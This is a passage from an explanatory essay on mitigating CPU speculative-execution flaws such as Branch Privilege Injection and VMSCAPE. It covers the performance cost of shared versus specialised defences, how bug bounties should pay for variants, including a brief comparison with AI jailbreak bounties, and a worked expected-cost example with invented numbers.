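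The software remedies for Branch Privilege Injection reuse techniques that developers already had. One combines retpoline with an existing Intel control, which slowed performance by up to 8.3%. Another turns off indirect branch prediction in the kernel. Reusing a defence saves a vendor the expense of designing, testing and distributing a new one, but it may slow customers' machines. The new microcode caused a smaller slowdown on the processor the researchers tested than the slowest software option did on a different one, and CyberInsider reports that the researchers considered the microcode essential for a robust fix.

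VMSCAPE shows how vendors can reuse a defence at first and specialise later for speed. According to the Linux kernel documentation, existing Spectre variant 2 defences protected ordinary programs but were not enough for programs that run virtual machines. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) said its existing mitigations could fix the problem. IBPB works on every affected Intel processor, although other methods may be faster on some. Linux developers began with IBPB everywhere because it worked across vendors, and the *History log* of the kernel's VMSCAPE page says that anyone who wanted faster versions for particular processors could add them later.

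About a month later, Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, called IBPB "an overkill" for newer Intel processors on which the attack depends only on branch history, and proposed clearing the history instead. This performed better than IBPB in 14 of his 21 tests, the same in three and worse in four. The small differences may mean little, since some tests ran faster with a mitigation than without one, probably because of measurement noise. But IBPB reduced performance by about 10% or more in two tests and by 9.4% in another, while clearing the history reduced it by at most 1.5% in those three.

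Starting with the broad defence, IBPB, was sensible because it protected people while developers worked out which processors needed less. Clearing only the branch history is faster but relies more on developers having understood the flaw correctly. If someone finds a version of VMSCAPE that doesn't depend on branch history, processors with only this narrower defence may be exposed to it, while IBPB might have stopped it.

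### Bounties for variants

Many companies pay outsiders a bounty for reporting flaws, so they have to decide whether a variant counts as a new discovery. A company can group variants differently for payment and for repair. Intel paid a bounty for interrupt injection even though it filed the attack under its existing guidance. The publication entry for Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), *Branch Privilege Injection*, also lists an Intel reward.

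How a vendor groups reports affects what researchers tell it. Suppose a vendor pays $10,000 for each root cause and treats later reports of the same cause as duplicates, unless a variant still works after the fix. A researcher who has found three variants earns $10,000 by reporting them together. If they report one and the vendor fixes only that one, they can report the second as a bypass and earn another $10,000, then do the same with the third. This gives researchers a reason to withhold the information the vendor most needs to write a complete patch.

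Paying in full for every variant would reward people for submitting trivial changes as separate discoveries. A better rule might pay $10,000 for the cause and $5,000 for each further variant in the same report. The researcher would then be sure of $20,000 for reporting all three together. Reporting one and waiting to report the others could earn $30,000, but a complete patch or someone else's report could leave the researcher with only $10,000.

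Bounties for AI jailbreaks raise a similar problem. If a programme pays only for a universal jailbreak, someone whose method works on two of eight questions has no financial reason to report it. They may keep it to themselves until they find methods for the other six. A smaller payment for partial jailbreaks would give them a reason to report it sooner.

### A worked decision

A team that can't afford a separate defence for every variant can compare its cost with the loss it would prevent. Let C be the yearly cost of the separate defence, q the chance that the shared mitigation misses the variant, e the chance that attackers exploit it within the year if so, and L the loss from an attack. Ignoring everything else the defence might do, it is worth buying without further investigation if

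C < q × e × L.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company spends $1 million a year on servers that run at full capacity, and a separate defence would slow them by 3%, so C is about $30,000. The company puts q at 20%, e at 5% and L at $2 million. The expected loss is then

20% × 5% × $2,000,000 = $20,000.

The $30,000 defence costs more than the expected loss, so if these were the only two choices, the company would do better to rely on the shared mitigation. But it can also pay $4,000 to test whether the shared mitigation stops the variant. If the test finds a gap, the expected loss rises to 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, and the defence becomes worth buying.

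| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the shared mitigation | 20% × 5% × $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Add the separate defence | Fixed | $30,000 |
| Test, and add the defence if there is a gap | $4,000 + 20% × $30,000 | $10,000 |

The test is the cheapest choice because there is an 80% chance it will save the company from buying a defence it doesn't need. Even if the test misses a quarter of gaps, the expected cost rises to $13,500, still below $20,000. A test isn't worth paying for if no result would change the decision. With e at 0.5%, for example, even a known gap would cause an expected loss of only $10,000, so the company wouldn't buy the defence whatever the test found.

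Companies can usually estimate C by measuring the slowdown on their own programs, and they can get a quote for the test. They know much less about the other inputs. If the shared mitigation prevents a necessary step, they can argue for a low q, but they may have little evidence for estimating q if the mitigation is a filter that has only been used against old attacks. L depends on what the attacker steals.

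The chance of exploitation is often the hardest to judge. In May 2025 Intel said it knew of no real-world exploits of transient execution flaws, which supports a low estimate, but defenders may have missed some attacks, and the chance can rise quickly once researchers publish working code.

With the other numbers fixed, testing is cheaper than relying on the shared mitigation when e is above 2.5%. The company therefore only has to judge whether e is likely to be above or below 2.5%, rather than estimate it exactly. If it thinks e is lower and skips the test, it should record the variant as an accepted risk, not as covered.
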